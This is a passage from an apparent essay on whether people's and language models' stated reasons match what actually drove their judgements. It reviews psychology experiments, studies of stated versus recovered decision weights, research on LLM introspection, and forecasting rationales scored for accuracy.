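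But each correlation compares only five average effects. If we treat the five factors as a sample of all those that could matter, a correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.91. Averaging also hides individual differences. A reader who was unusually bothered by the coffee, and knew it, would barely affect the averages. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, cite later studies in which people predicted their own responses better than observers could. They think it is far too strong to claim that observers do just as well.

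### Asking at the right time and about the right thing

The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon objected that people's answers depend on how and when experimenters ask. In their view, people who think aloud while they work only have to put into words what they are already attending to. To explain afterwards why they did something, they may have to work out something they never thought about, which invites the theorising that Nisbett and Wilson describe. Ericsson later added that people can also accurately recall their thoughts just after a task that took less than five or ten seconds.

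This suggests that organisers who want to know how the engineer reaches 20% should record her talking as she works, instead of asking her to fill in a box later. They would at least learn whether she mentioned the base rate before the number. But thinking aloud captures only what a person attends to. A shopper might have said "this pair feels slightly better than the last one" without noticing that she was moving to the right.

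Newell and Shanks think something like this happened. They argue that a fair test of awareness must meet four conditions. Answers should not depend on irrelevant pressures, such as the wish to look sensible. The questions should concern the information that drove the choice, and should come during the choice or very soon after it. People should also have the same prompts when they explain their choice as when they made it.

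Newell and Shanks argue that the stocking study fails the condition about asking for the right information, and they credit this argument to Smith and Miller. Shoppers examined the stockings from left to right. Suppose they compared each pair with the one before and preferred the current pair if it seemed no worse. Because the stockings were identical, this rule would always lead them to choose the right-most pair. Position would matter only because it set the order of the comparisons, and a shopper who said she chose on quality would be describing her rule correctly. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views flats from Monday to Thursday and takes the one she saw on Thursday. It would be odd to say that the day of the week unconsciously influenced that choice.

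This is a plausible explanation, though nobody asked the shoppers whether they were using such a rule. If they were, their explanations would be less wrong but still incomplete. They would be leaving out an influence instead of inventing a reason, to use the earlier distinction, but that influence decided which of four identical pairs they praised. The objection is weaker against the anchoring study, where the experimenters asked about the anchor itself immediately after the estimates, and participants' answers still didn't match its actual influence.

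*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, defends introspection on conceptual grounds and reports no new data on the stockings. It argues that sceptics have confused the process of deciding, which people can introspect, with the psychological causes of that process, which they cannot. It also argues that sceptics mistake reasoning and retrospection for introspection. Even if both points are right, they defend introspection better than they defend rationales, because a panel that asks the engineer "why 20%?" is asking about causes, and she will probably answer by remembering and reasoning.

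Newell and Shanks conclude much more broadly from their review that there is little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions in the areas they cover. Sher and Winkielman (2014) accept that poor measures of awareness limit the evidence, but reply that Newell and Shanks understate how much evidence there is. They add that the mind's structure makes it likely that people can use information without being able to report using it. This dispute matters little for judging rationales, because a reader learns no more about an influence from a person who was briefly aware of it and failed to report it than from one who was never aware of it.

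### Reasons for choices that people did not make

In 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues published a method for detecting when an individual is explaining a choice they didn't make. They showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter presented the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In some of these trials, the experimenter used a card trick to present the rejected photograph instead.

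Participants spotted about 13% of the swaps at the time. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, put the total at no more than 26% after adding those that came to light in later interviews. They call this failure "choice blindness". Johansson told the BPS Research Digest, a news service of the British Psychological Society, that the interviews ruled out the possibility that people had noticed but were too embarrassed to say so. The same researchers later switched jams and teas on 180 supermarket shoppers, who noticed about a third of the swaps.

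The participants who missed a swap then explained why they preferred the face in front of them. Some cited features that only the rejected face had, so these could not have been their reasons for the original choice. Johansson and colleagues had expected such explanations to be less emotional, less detailed and less certain than explanations of real choices. Independent raters who didn't know which explanations were which found no difference on any of the three.

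Raters might have missed subtler signs, so Johansson and colleagues analysed the wording of explanations from a later study, in which 80 people had four seconds for each choice. They encouraged some participants to keep talking for up to a minute, which lengthened the average explanation from 20 words to 97. After excluding swaps that participants had noticed and some unusable recordings, they had 228 explanations of real choices and 163 of swapped ones. One participant said that the face she was shown reminded her of a good friend, and another complained that the *other* woman had a pointier chin. The researchers counted many kinds of word and statistically compared the texts' meanings, but found very few differences between the two sets.

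The likelihood ratio introduced earlier is close to 1 for these explanations, so a reader learns almost nothing from them about whether the speaker chose that face. The reasons people give for their real choices could still be true, even if they read exactly like the invented ones.

The experiment also challenges Ericsson's claim about short tasks. People chose within seconds, knew beforehand that they would have to explain some of their choices, and did so immediately. But the experimenters asked for reasons instead of a record of thoughts, and the choice mattered little. An engineer who has spent a day on an estimate of 20% would surely notice if the facilitator read it back as 60%, but she might not notice 23% and could probably defend it.

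### Criteria chosen to suit the candidate

Experts usually have to weigh several considerations, often with no agreed way to do it. In *Constructed Criteria* (2005), Uhlmann and Cohen studied how people use this freedom by asking volunteers to evaluate applicants for the job of police chief. Some applicants had a good formal education, while others were "streetwise", with experience of tough neighbourhoods. The experimenters varied which strength went with a man's name and which with a woman's.

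The volunteers changed their view of what the job needed, rather than crediting the man with strengths he lacked. They considered education more important when the man was educated than when he was streetwise. When the job was a professorship in women's studies, the bias favoured women instead. In a further experiment, volunteers had to commit to the criteria before learning the applicant's gender, and the discrimination disappeared.

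This task is closer to a panel's work than picking stockings, although the volunteers were not experienced recruiters and the hiring decision was hypothetical. A colleague who read "We chose him because the job needs an educated officer" would find nothing wrong with the reason. The bias can be seen only by comparing groups of volunteers who saw different pairings of name and strength. A real hiring committee considers its candidates once, so it can't make this comparison.

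The stated reason may be partly true. Since committing to criteria early removed the discrimination, the shifting criteria probably helped to produce it. A volunteer may have come to think that education mattered because that criterion favoured the man, and then chosen him on that basis. Her explanation would accurately describe how she applied the criterion but omit why she adopted it, which a rejected candidate would care about most.

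The engineer can do the same thing with a reference class. She can compare the new station with all pumping stations if 20% feels right, or only with those built on flood plains if 35% does. Asking her to choose the comparison group before she sees how often the stations in each group opened late removes one way of fitting the reason to the number, though she could still ignore the group's record when she writes her estimate.

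### When to ask for a rationale

Besides having people commit to criteria early, another way to change the order of events is to tell them before they form a judgement that they will have to justify it. Lerner and Tetlock's review of the research, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), found that this tends to make people think more self-critically, at least under favourable conditions. People who are told only after they have committed to a judgement tend to look for ways to defend it.

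In a 1983 experiment by Tetlock, people read the evidence in a criminal case and judged whether the defendant was guilty. Those who didn't have to justify their judgement gave too much weight to the evidence that came first, as did those who learned only after reading the evidence that they would have to justify it. Those who knew from the start did not show this bias. All the groups had the same evidence, so the early warning apparently changed how people took it in, which a warning given after they had read it could not do.

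Lerner and Tetlock add that people should not know the audience's opinion, because they otherwise drift towards it. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and how people reach their judgements rather than about a particular result. Even under these conditions, the pressure to justify can make some errors worse. People may use irrelevant information because they don't realise they should ignore it, or choose whichever option is easiest to defend.

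In elicitation, organisers should therefore tell experts that they will be asked for a rationale before they read the evidence file. They should ask how each expert is working towards a number, and the facilitator should not reveal the number he expects. Organisers who collect reasons only after the final estimates, as in the MRC protocol, can still warn experts at the start. Without that warning, they are asking for reasons when people are most inclined to defend themselves.

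An early warning might also make rationales more accurate by changing how experts reach their estimates. If the engineer knows that she must justify her figure, she may stick to the base rate because it is easy to cite, and disregard her feeling that this contractor is in trouble. Her rationale would then truthfully describe how she reached 20%, but her estimate would leave out whatever her experience could have added.

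### From the laboratory to ordinary expert work

These experiments can't provide a general error rate for explanations. Nisbett and Wilson say that they chose most of their situations because they expected people to be wrong about them. But they were poor at predicting which influences would have an effect, so this selection may have had less effect than one might expect. They also concede that people might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that some other influence people named could have mattered more than the one under study. In the swapped-face experiments, the share of swaps that people miss measures how well the card trick works, not how often people misdescribe their real choices.

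Measuring how often engineers' rationales are wrong would require a representative sample of their judgements and independent knowledge of what influenced each one. Experimenters have that knowledge only for influences they planted, and they plant the ones they find interesting. Expertise could lower or raise the error rate. An engineer who calculates her estimate on paper has a record of the steps, which the shoppers did not have. But she also knows many more respectable reasons than a shopper does, and can use one to justify almost any number.

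Nisbett and Wilson's theory predicts that many rationales will be right. A base rate at the top of the evidence file is easy to notice, and everybody expects it to affect an estimate, so an engineer who used it will say so. But the same expectation would lead her to cite it even if she had gone by feel, so a panel could have mostly accurate rationales and still have no way of spotting the inaccurate ones. Morris and colleagues later obtained more favourable results for self-report by comparing what people said with weights estimated from many of their choices.

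### Why people rationalise

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue in *Why Do Humans Reason?* (2011) that reasoning evolved mainly to help us persuade others, justify ourselves, and examine other people's reasons so that we aren't misled. This would explain why people argue mostly for their own side and settle for weak arguments, since a listener will object if an argument isn't good enough. The theory also predicts that people will be more demanding when they evaluate someone else's argument.

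Trouche, Johansson, Hall and Mercier tested that prediction in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016) by borrowing the idea of the swapped photograph. People solved reasoning problems and gave an argument for each answer. They then evaluated arguments presented as someone else's, one of which was their own. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected their own argument. They were more likely to reject it when their original answer had been wrong, so hostility to strangers doesn't fully explain the rejections.

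On this account, the engineer's rationale is a poor record of how she reached 20% because its purpose is to persuade her colleagues to accept that estimate. It might still improve the panel's answer if her colleagues are as critical as the theory predicts. Organisers therefore have a reason to circulate rationales while people can still change their estimates, even if they don't trust the rationales to show how those estimates were formed.

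In *Rationalization Is Rational* (2020), Fiery Cushman argues that rationalisation can also help a person's own reasoning. Habit, instinct and social norms guide behaviour, he points out, and often contain useful information that the person has never put into words. When someone acts on a habit and then invents beliefs and desires that would have made the act sensible, her account of why she acted is false. But this account, which Cushman calls a useful fiction, may turn the information in the habit into a belief that she can use in later reasoning.

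Suppose the engineer has visited dozens of building sites and has a bad feeling about this one. She raises her estimate, then looks for a reason and decides that the contractor has too few electricians, which she had not thought about before. If her feeling came from half-noticed signs of understaffing, her invented reason is true of this site, and she can now check the number of electricians at the next one.

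Cushman's account depends on people coming to believe the reasons they invent, and there is some evidence that they do. In the study with 80 participants, people who had unknowingly received the face they rejected were more likely to choose it when they saw the same pair again, and the effect was related to how long they had talked about it. The new preference did not reflect useful knowledge that people were unaware of, because a card trick had produced the "choice" they were explaining. Similarly, if the engineer's bad feeling came from a sleepless night, she would still find a reason for it, and she might apply that reason at the next site.

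## Stated weights compared with weights recovered from decisions

If the engineer applies her invented reason at the next site, her later estimates will depend on how many electricians each contractor has. Anyone with enough of those estimates could check this without planting a cue. For this kind of check, researchers collect many decisions by one person, estimate from them how much each factor mattered (its recovered weight), and compare the results with the importance the person claims for each factor. They can test language models in almost the same way.

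### From choices to weights

Suppose a researcher shows the engineer 300 pairs of planned pumping stations and asks which station in each pair is more likely to open late. Three attributes describe each station: the contractor's record of delays, the difficulty of the ground and the number of outstanding permits. Each attribute runs from 0 for the best station in the set to 1 for the worst. If $d_i$ is station A's value on attribute $i$ minus station B's, logistic regression assumes that

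$$P(\text{she picks A}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1 d_1 + w_2 d_2 + w_3 d_3)}}$$

and finds the weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ that make her actual choices most probable.

The weights are easy to calculate if each pair differs on only one attribute, by half the scale. Suppose she compares 100 pairs that differ only in the contractor and picks the station with the worse contractor 82 times. The odds are 82 to 18, and their natural logarithm is 1.52. Dividing by the difference of 0.5 gives a weight of about 3.0. If, in similar sets of 100 pairs, she picks the station with harder ground 68 times and the one with more outstanding permits 56 times, those weights are about 1.5 and 0.5. Real studies usually vary all the attributes at once and use regression to separate their effects.

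The researcher then asks her to divide 100 points between the attributes by how much each mattered. She gives 50 to the contractor, 40 to the ground and 10 to the permits. Her recovered weights, scaled to total 100, are 60, 30 and 10. The correlation between her stated and recovered weights is 0.92.

Stated weights can correlate highly with recovered weights and still be far off, because correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the answers. Suppose a colleague's choices yield the same recovered weights, but he rates the three attributes 100, 95 and 90 out of 100. His ratings correlate with the recovered weights at 0.99, although they make the contractor barely more important than the permits when it mattered six times as much in his choices. "Importance" is also ambiguous. The engineer might call permits vital because a station can't open without them, while her choices give them little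 weight because the stations in this set differ little in their permits.

### When attributes go together

Suppose bad contractors always get the difficult ground, so that $d_1$ and $d_2$ are equal in every pair. The first two terms of the formula then sum to $(w_1 + w_2)d_1$, so weights of 3 and 1.5 predict the same choices as weights of 4.5 and 0, or 0 and 4.5. If the engineer writes that she ignores the contractor and looks only at the ground, her choices on such pairs could not prove her wrong, however many pairs she judged.

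With weaker correlations, the weights can still be estimated, but less precisely. If two attributes have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error of each weight grows by a factor of roughly $1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$, which is 3.2 when $\rho$ is 0.95. A standard error of 0.5 on the contractor's weight would become 1.6, and the 95% interval around 3.0 would run from about −0.1 to 6.1.

Experimenters avoid this problem by inventing cases in which the attributes vary independently. Some of these cases look odd to experts, who may not judge them as they would real ones. Records of real decisions don't have that drawback, but their attributes are often correlated. An elicitation panel seldom gives a researcher enough cases of either kind, since each expert answers a limited number of questions, often about different quantities.

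### Experts' knowledge of their own weights

Slovic and Lichtenstein (1971), in *Comparison of Bayesian and regression approaches to the study of information processing*, reviewed several early studies of how people described their weights. In all of them, people overestimated how much weight they gave to minor factors and underestimated how much they relied on a few major ones. An engineer who made this mistake might list six considerations in her rationale when two of them accounted for nearly all her estimates. Her rationale would mislead readers about what drove her estimates, even though she had not invented or omitted any reasons.

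People may know more about their weights than they can put into numbers. Reilly and Doherty found in 1989 that people could recognise their own weighting even when they had stated it inaccurately. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* reports a related test in which 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policies from sets that included other doctors' policies. The doctors were no better at identifying the policies they had stated than the ones the researchers had recovered statistically. If a doctor's stated policy were her settled view of how she prescribes, she should have found it easier to identify than the recovered one.

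How well people's stated reasons match their decisions also depends on how researchers ask. *Simply criminal* reports a study of burglars who judged whether homes were occupied. In models of their decisions, the most important cue was whether a vehicle was present, and most burglars correctly identified the top cue in their own models. Their answers to an open-ended question matched the cues in the models better than their ratings did. This is encouraging for written rationales, which are usually open-ended, although naming the main factor is easier than saying how much each one counted.

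Mandeep Dhami's *Psychological Models of Professional Decision Making* (2003) tested two models of how judges in two English courts made bail decisions. One model weighed the relevant information as due process requires, and the other was a simple rule that used only a few pieces of information. The simple rule predicted the decisions better, because the judges had followed earlier decisions by the police, the prosecution and the previous bench, which Dhami called "passing the buck". Those earlier decisions were not significantly related to the characteristics of the case. A judge who explained a refusal of bail by the seriousness of the offence could therefore be giving a good legal reason that had made little difference to the decision.

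That conclusion depends on checking the judges' stated reasons against the right model, and the model that fits best may vary between courts. In *On the complexity of traffic judges' decisions*, Leiser and Schatzberg (2008) used 639 case files from traffic courts to compare the same kind of rule with models that weigh several factors, and did not reproduce Dhami's result. The offences and the information available to the judges differed between the two studies, so both could be right about their own courts.

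Some decisions may not follow fixed weights. In another study, Dhami sent more than 80 magistrates a set of 27 hypothetical bail cases, along with duplicates of seven of them with only the name changed. According to The Independent's *JPs inconsistent on bail decisions erratic*, more than two-thirds of the magistrates decided at least one case differently the second time, yet they were highly confident in their decisions. Fixed weights on the facts of a case would produce the same decision each time, so they can account for these differences only as noise. The noisier someone's decisions are, the less of them any stated weights can explain.

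### Choosing homes and films

Ordinary people did much better in five recent studies by Morris, Carlson and colleagues, reported in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. The studies involved 1,144 people in the United States. In three of them, each participant made 100 choices between two options, with a table listing nine attributes of each. Two of these used imaginary rental homes, which differed in size, kitchen quality, nearby traffic and other attributes. The third used real films, and participants had to watch the trailer of one film they had chosen. The instructions told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but did not say they would later have to describe this.

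Morris and colleagues fitted models of three common shortcuts, which people can combine, as well as a model in which people weigh all the attributes. Someone taking a shortcut might choose on a single attribute, give equal weight to every attribute she considers, or note which option is better on each attribute but not by how much. Only 40% of participants used none of these shortcuts. Studies in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone weighed the attributes in full, so some of the errors they attributed to poor self-knowledge may therefore have come from fitting the wrong model.

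The average correlation between a person's stated and recovered weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. About half of the participants choosing homes used a single attribute, so they only had to name that attribute to report their weights. Excluding participants who used a single attribute, the averages were 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52.

People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which of the shortcuts they had used, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

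The other two studies tested for privileged access. Each of 421 observers saw all the choices of one earlier participant and tried to work out that person's weights and shortcuts. Observers earned more money for accurate answers and the choosers did not, but the choosers' average correlation was still higher, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. In Nisbett and Bellows's experiment, by contrast, observers who had not read the applicant's file matched the readers' reports closely.

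This is fairly good evidence that people know something about their own choices that an onlooker can't easily see, but weaker evidence that they learn it by introspection. A chooser might know from past experience that she hates small homes. Morris and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, and observers did no better when they were demographically similar to the chooser. The observers also estimated the weights without fitting a model. An observer who fitted the same models to the choices would have beaten every chooser, since those models supply the "correct" weights. The choosers' advantage was that they could report the weights without doing that analysis.

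Morris and colleagues described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists, who on average predicted a correlation of 0.44, much lower than the actual result. The highest prediction was 0.80, made by three of them. Their average prediction for the shortcuts, 36%, was almost exactly right. They seem to have assumed that the older literature on poor self-knowledge applies to more kinds of choice than it does.

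Individual accuracy ranged from near perfect to worse than chance. None of the personal characteristics that Morris and colleagues measured reliably predicted it, including how much insight people believed they had into themselves. The organisers of an elicitation panel therefore couldn't identify the accurate self-reporters by asking experts how well they know their own minds.

The engineer's task is harder in one respect, because she has to notice a factor before she can weigh or report it, while the participants were shown all nine attributes, labelled. Participants also described in their own words how they had chosen. These descriptions are the closest thing in the experiments to a rationale, but Morris and colleagues did not analyse them.

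### Language models with random preferences

With a language model, an experimenter can choose the weights as well as recover them. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) did this in *Self-Interpretability* with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. They invented preferences for 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, was buying a flat. Each character had a random weight between −100 and 100 for each of five attributes, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The researchers then fine-tuned the models (trained them further) on 5,000 examples that showed which option each character chose, but not the weights.

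The models learned the preferences well. Weights recovered from their new choices correlated with the random weights at 0.84 and 0.87. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models how heavily they were weighting each attribute on a character's behalf. The reported weights correlated with the recovered weights at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini.

The fine-tuned models could not have worked out their weights by rereading their choices, because no conversation contained both choices and reports. They also could not have relied on common sense about what people like, because when Plunkett and colleagues put the same questions to the original models, the reports had correlations of only 0.10 and −0.01 with the fine-tuned models' weights.

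Next, the researchers trained the models on correct reports for some characters and tested them on others. They also tested the models on 100 new characters for whom they had instilled no preferences, so the models had to use their existing, or native, ideas of what such characters would want.

| Weights reported | GPT-4o before | GPT-4o after | GPT-4o-mini before | GPT-4o-mini after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
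| Instilled by training | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Native | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

The improvement on native preferences matters most for practical use, because developers want to know about influences on a model that they did not put there. This improvement came entirely from practice at reporting instilled weights. But common sense is harder to rule out as an explanation for accurate reports of native preferences. A model might choose Jean Valjean's breakfast cereal using ordinary ideas about what people like, then use the same ideas to guess its weights. The training could also have taught the models to use the −100 to 100 scale more consistently, which might raise the correlation without improving their self-knowledge.

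The correlations alone don't support Plunkett and colleagues' description of the reports as quantitative. Suppose a model's reports reflected only whether a character wanted more or less of each attribute, not how much the attribute mattered. With weights spread evenly between −100 and 100, the correlation would be 0.87 if every direction were right and 0.54 if 81% were.

They also note that the trained models' correlations are close to 0.80, the highest observed in people. The comparison is loose because the human figures average a separate correlation for each person over nine attributes, while the model figures pool 500 attributes across all the characters.

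### Do the models introspect?

Plunkett and colleagues do not claim that the models introspected. The training that gave a model a preference might also have trained it to describe that preference correctly. Similarly, if the engineer's colleagues had often told her that she worries too much about contractors, she could repeat this accurately without having noticed anything about how she reached today's 20%.

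*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense, privileged access and second-order computation. Privileged access requires that the model be unable to answer correctly from its input text alone. Second-order computation requires that the report come from an internal state that represents something about the model's other states. Accuracy can't establish this second condition. In the paper's example, a program prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number passes a threshold. The message could be reliable even though the program doesn't represent its own workings as such.

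Singh and colleagues re-examined two kinds of experiment that other researchers had taken as evidence of introspection. In one, researchers sort sentences into two groups according to a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. They give the model some sentences with their group labels and ask it to predict the labels of new ones. Singh and colleagues showed that a simple classifier with access only to the input words did as well as the model. When they constructed labels that no longer followed the sentences' meaning, the model did little better than always guessing the more common label. The model could therefore have succeeded in the original experiment by using the text of the sentences, without access to its activations.

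The other experiment comes from Jack Lindsey at Anthropic, which makes Claude. He altered Claude models' activations to insert a concept and asked whether they detected an injected "thought", which they sometimes did. Nothing in the text reveals the alteration, so the test meets the condition of privileged access. Singh and colleagues could not alter Claude's activations, so they used openly available models and added trials in which the prompt merely told the model that it was obsessed with a concept. Two of the models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, detected real injections fairly often and raised few false alarms on ordinary trials. But they also reported injections when only the prompt had changed, and they still couldn't tell the two apart when given a separate answer for altered prompts. They may have been detecting only that something was unusual. Singh and colleagues do not conclude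 that models are incapable of introspection, and they think training could probably teach a model to distinguish injections from altered prompts.

They regard Plunkett and colleagues' study as the most carefully controlled positive result of its kind. It meets the condition of privileged access only if the observer sees nothing but the question put to the model, because an observer who could also collect the model's choices could recover the weights by regression. Whether it meets the second condition is unresolved, because fine-tuning may have stored a fact such as "Macbeth likes low ceilings", which the model retrieves when asked, without monitoring how it makes any particular choice.

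Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for physical traces of the difference. They repeated the experiment with Qwen3, a family of open models, and saved copies of the largest at several points in its training. In an early copy, the recovered weights already had a correlation of 0.82 with the instilled weights, but the reported weights had a correlation of only 0.25 with the recovered ones. In a later copy, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had not been trained to report its weights. A model can therefore choose consistently by preferences that it can't yet describe. The smaller Qwen3 models learned to choose well but never reported their weights accurately.

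Atkinson and colleagues then trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on a new character's choices. One model in each pair started from the early copy and the other from the late copy. Both chose well, but only the one from the late copy reported accurately. The researchers estimated how much each newly trained part contributed to choosing and to reporting. On a measure where 1 means the two tasks relied on the same parts in the same proportions, the accurate reporters averaged 0.34 and the inaccurate ones 0.08. The researchers also kept only the parts that mattered most for one task and tested the model on the other. Accurate reporters needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than inaccurate ones to recover the same share of the effect.

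This is some evidence against the idea that accurate reports come from a stored description unconnected to the preferences themselves. If they did, choosing and reporting should use largely separate parts of the model. But a model can use the same parts for both without representing its own states, so Singh and colleagues' second condition remains unmet. The scores for the two groups also overlap, so a particular model's score isn't enough to tell whether its report comes from the process it describes. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score might be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right answer through an unrelated process.

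### Questions that weights can't answer

Suppose two engineers produce the same estimates for 300 stations. One looks up the base rate and then adjusts for the contractor. The other reacts to the contractor's name, settles on a number and then checks it against the base rate. A regression gives them identical weights because it uses only their final estimates, which contain no information about the order of the steps. Morris and colleagues tested people's reports of one aspect of the process, the shortcuts they used, and most people reported the wrong combination.

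The method also misses influences that nobody recorded. When the engineer compares pairs of stations, anything that affects both equally cancels out. If a recent lawsuit has made her pessimistic about every project, all her probabilities could be ten points too high without changing her choices between stations. She could report her three weights accurately and still leave out the lawsuit.

Weights also summarise many decisions, while a rationale usually explains one. The engineer may generally give most weight to the contractor but raise her estimate for this station because she saw a photograph of the flooded site. If she then said she relied mainly on the contractor, she would be describing her usual practice rather than how she reached this estimate.

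The experiments on models provide even less evidence about chains of thought. Plunkett and colleagues asked models for numbers alone, and tested whether they can report an influence when asked about it, not whether they mention it unprompted while reasoning towards an answer. Atkinson and colleagues also switched off written reasoning in nearly all their tests. In one run with it switched on, the early copies reported their weights much more accurately, but nobody checked whether the written reasoning had produced those reports.

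## Whether rationales predict accuracy

Weights recovered from an engineer's estimates show which factors influenced the estimates, but not whether the estimates were accurate. Researchers can check accuracy in forecasting tournaments, where people enter probabilities for future events, such as an election result or a ceasefire, often with a few sentences of explanation. The organisers score the probabilities once the outcomes are known, so researchers can see which kinds of rationale go with accurate forecasts. Even if better rationales go with better forecasts, the rationales may not record better reasoning.

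The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability $f$ and the outcome $o$, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

$$\text{BS} = (f - o)^2$$

If the engineer gives a 20% chance that a station will open late, she scores $(0.2 - 1)^2 = 0.64$ if it does and 0.04 if it opens on time. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 every time.

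A single score is weak evidence of good judgement. Suppose one in five stations opens late, and the engineer gives each station a 20% chance of doing so while her colleague gives each 40%. Over many stations her average score is better, at 0.16 to his 0.20, but he scores better than she does whenever a station opens late. Luck therefore obscures much of any relation between a single rationale and its score.

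### Sixty patterns of reasoning

*Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied rationales from a geopolitical forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Rationales were optional, and many forecasters chose a stock phrase such as "Affirming prior forecast", which appears over 37,000 times. The researchers therefore kept only each person's first rationale on a yes-or-no question, provided it had at least ten words. This left 55,463 rationales, half of them no longer than 35 words.

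Before scoring the full set of rationales, the researchers listed sixty patterns of reasoning and predicted how each would relate to accuracy. "Statistical reasoning", for example, includes finding a comparison class and working out a base rate. "Simplification bias" means oversimplifying a complex situation. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored each rationale 0, 1 or 2 on every pattern. The researchers dropped ten patterns that rarely appeared and combined the other fifty into one score, using a form of regression that leaves out patterns that add little. They fitted the regression on part of the data and tested it on the rest.

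They compared each forecast with the median of up to eleven forecasts that other people had just made on the same question, so nobody gained by picking easy questions. The combined score had a correlation of 0.19 with this relative accuracy. They also averaged each person's scores over a season if the person had written at least ten rationales in it, which gave 1,770 cases. These averages had a correlation of 0.51 with the person's accuracy over the season, which is higher largely because averaging removes much of the luck. On the same texts, scores from older programs, which mostly count types of words, had correlations of 0.06 for single forecasts and 0.39 for season averages.

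If scores and accuracy both followed bell curves, a correlation of 0.51 would mean that a forecaster with an above-median rationale score had about a 67% chance of above-median accuracy, which is useful but far from certain. Past accuracy is a better guide where it is available. In a comparison across seasons, forecasters' accuracy in the current season had an average correlation of 0.70 with their accuracy in the previous season and 0.55 with their rationale score. An elicitation panel with good seed questions would therefore probably choose experts better by their accuracy on those questions than by reading their reasons.

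At the level of forecasters, 36 patterns clearly correlated with accuracy, 34 of them in the predicted direction. Gut feeling, simplification and one-sided use of evidence went with worse forecasts. One of the two exceptions was complaining that the situation was too complex to forecast, which went with slightly better forecasts.

The combined score was much better at finding weak forecasts than at distinguishing excellent forecasts from decent ones. When the researchers sorted the forecasts into nine equal groups by rationale score, the lowest group's Brier scores were on average 0.13 worse than the recent crowd's. By the third group, the gap was only 0.04. Accuracy then improved by 0.01 across the middle three groups and 0.02 across the top three. The results for forecasters showed more improvement among the higher-scoring groups than the results for individual forecasts did, but the largest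 gain was again at the bottom.

GPT-4o was given the probability as well as the text, so some of the combined score's success may have come from the probability itself. *Written Justifications are Key to Aggregate Crowdsourced Forecasts* (Kotamraju and Blanco, 2021) measured how much text adds to the numbers. It trained a neural network to predict the answers to questions on a public forecasting site from the forecasts submitted each day. The network was right on 78.0% of days with the probabilities alone and 80.2% when the written justifications were added. The texts therefore contained some information that the numbers did not, although in the last quarter of the time a question was open, a simple weighted vote of recent forecasts beat every version of the network.

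### What human readers reward

In the last season of the intelligence agency's tournament, other forecasters rated some of the rationales for usefulness on a scale of 1 to 5, guided by a checklist of good forecasting practice. Karvetski and colleagues analysed 5,190 rationales that had at least three ratings each. The average rating correlated at 0.07 with a forecast's accuracy, compared with 0.23 for the pattern score on the same texts.

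Raters strongly favored longer rationales. Their ratings correlated at 0.62 with the square root of the word count, although length and accuracy were almost uncorrelated in this sample (−0.03). Raters also rewarded factual statements much more than was justified by how well such statements predicted accuracy. Extreme confidence was the strongest sign of a poor forecast once the other patterns were taken into account, but it had almost no effect on the ratings. Raters did not agree closely with each other, and the average correlation between two people's ratings of the same rationales was 0.33.

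If analysts weight experts by their rationales, as some guidelines allow, the engineer could gain influence by writing three paragraphs about the contractor instead of one, even if her estimate stayed at 20%. The raters were responding to what Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility, which here was a poor guide even to accuracy.

But the comparison was uneven. The raters didn't see the probability, although they had forecast the same questions. GPT-4o's training data also ran as late as October 2023, so it might have included the outcomes of events from 2011 to 2015. If so, GPT-4o could have given lower scores to rationales that argued for the wrong outcome, even without being told to.

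To address this second concern, Karvetski and colleagues applied their scoring formula, without refitting it, to 42,809 rationales from a later experiment. Participants gave percentile estimates of quantities for 24 questions. The correct answers became known in summer 2025, too late for GPT-4o to have learned them. Raters judged how helpful each rationale was for updating their own forecasts.

| Correlation with accuracy | Tournament, per forecast | Tournament, per forecaster | Later experiment, per forecast | Later experiment, per forecaster |
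|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pattern score | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| Human ratings | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.33 |

The pattern score still predicted accuracy, so knowledge of the outcomes can't explain all of its earlier success. But for single forecasts, human raters now did slightly better. They may have found it easier to judge whether a text would help them than whether it followed a checklist. The questions and the form of the estimates also differed, so the results don't show which change mattered. Raters still tended to give longer rationales higher ratings (a correlation of 0.53).

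The later experiment provides stronger evidence for the pattern score's lead at the level of forecasters. The tournament comparison included only 141 people, and the gap between 0.50 and 0.40 could have been due to chance. The gap was clear in the later experiment, which included 2,221 people.

### Reasons for expecting a finding to replicate

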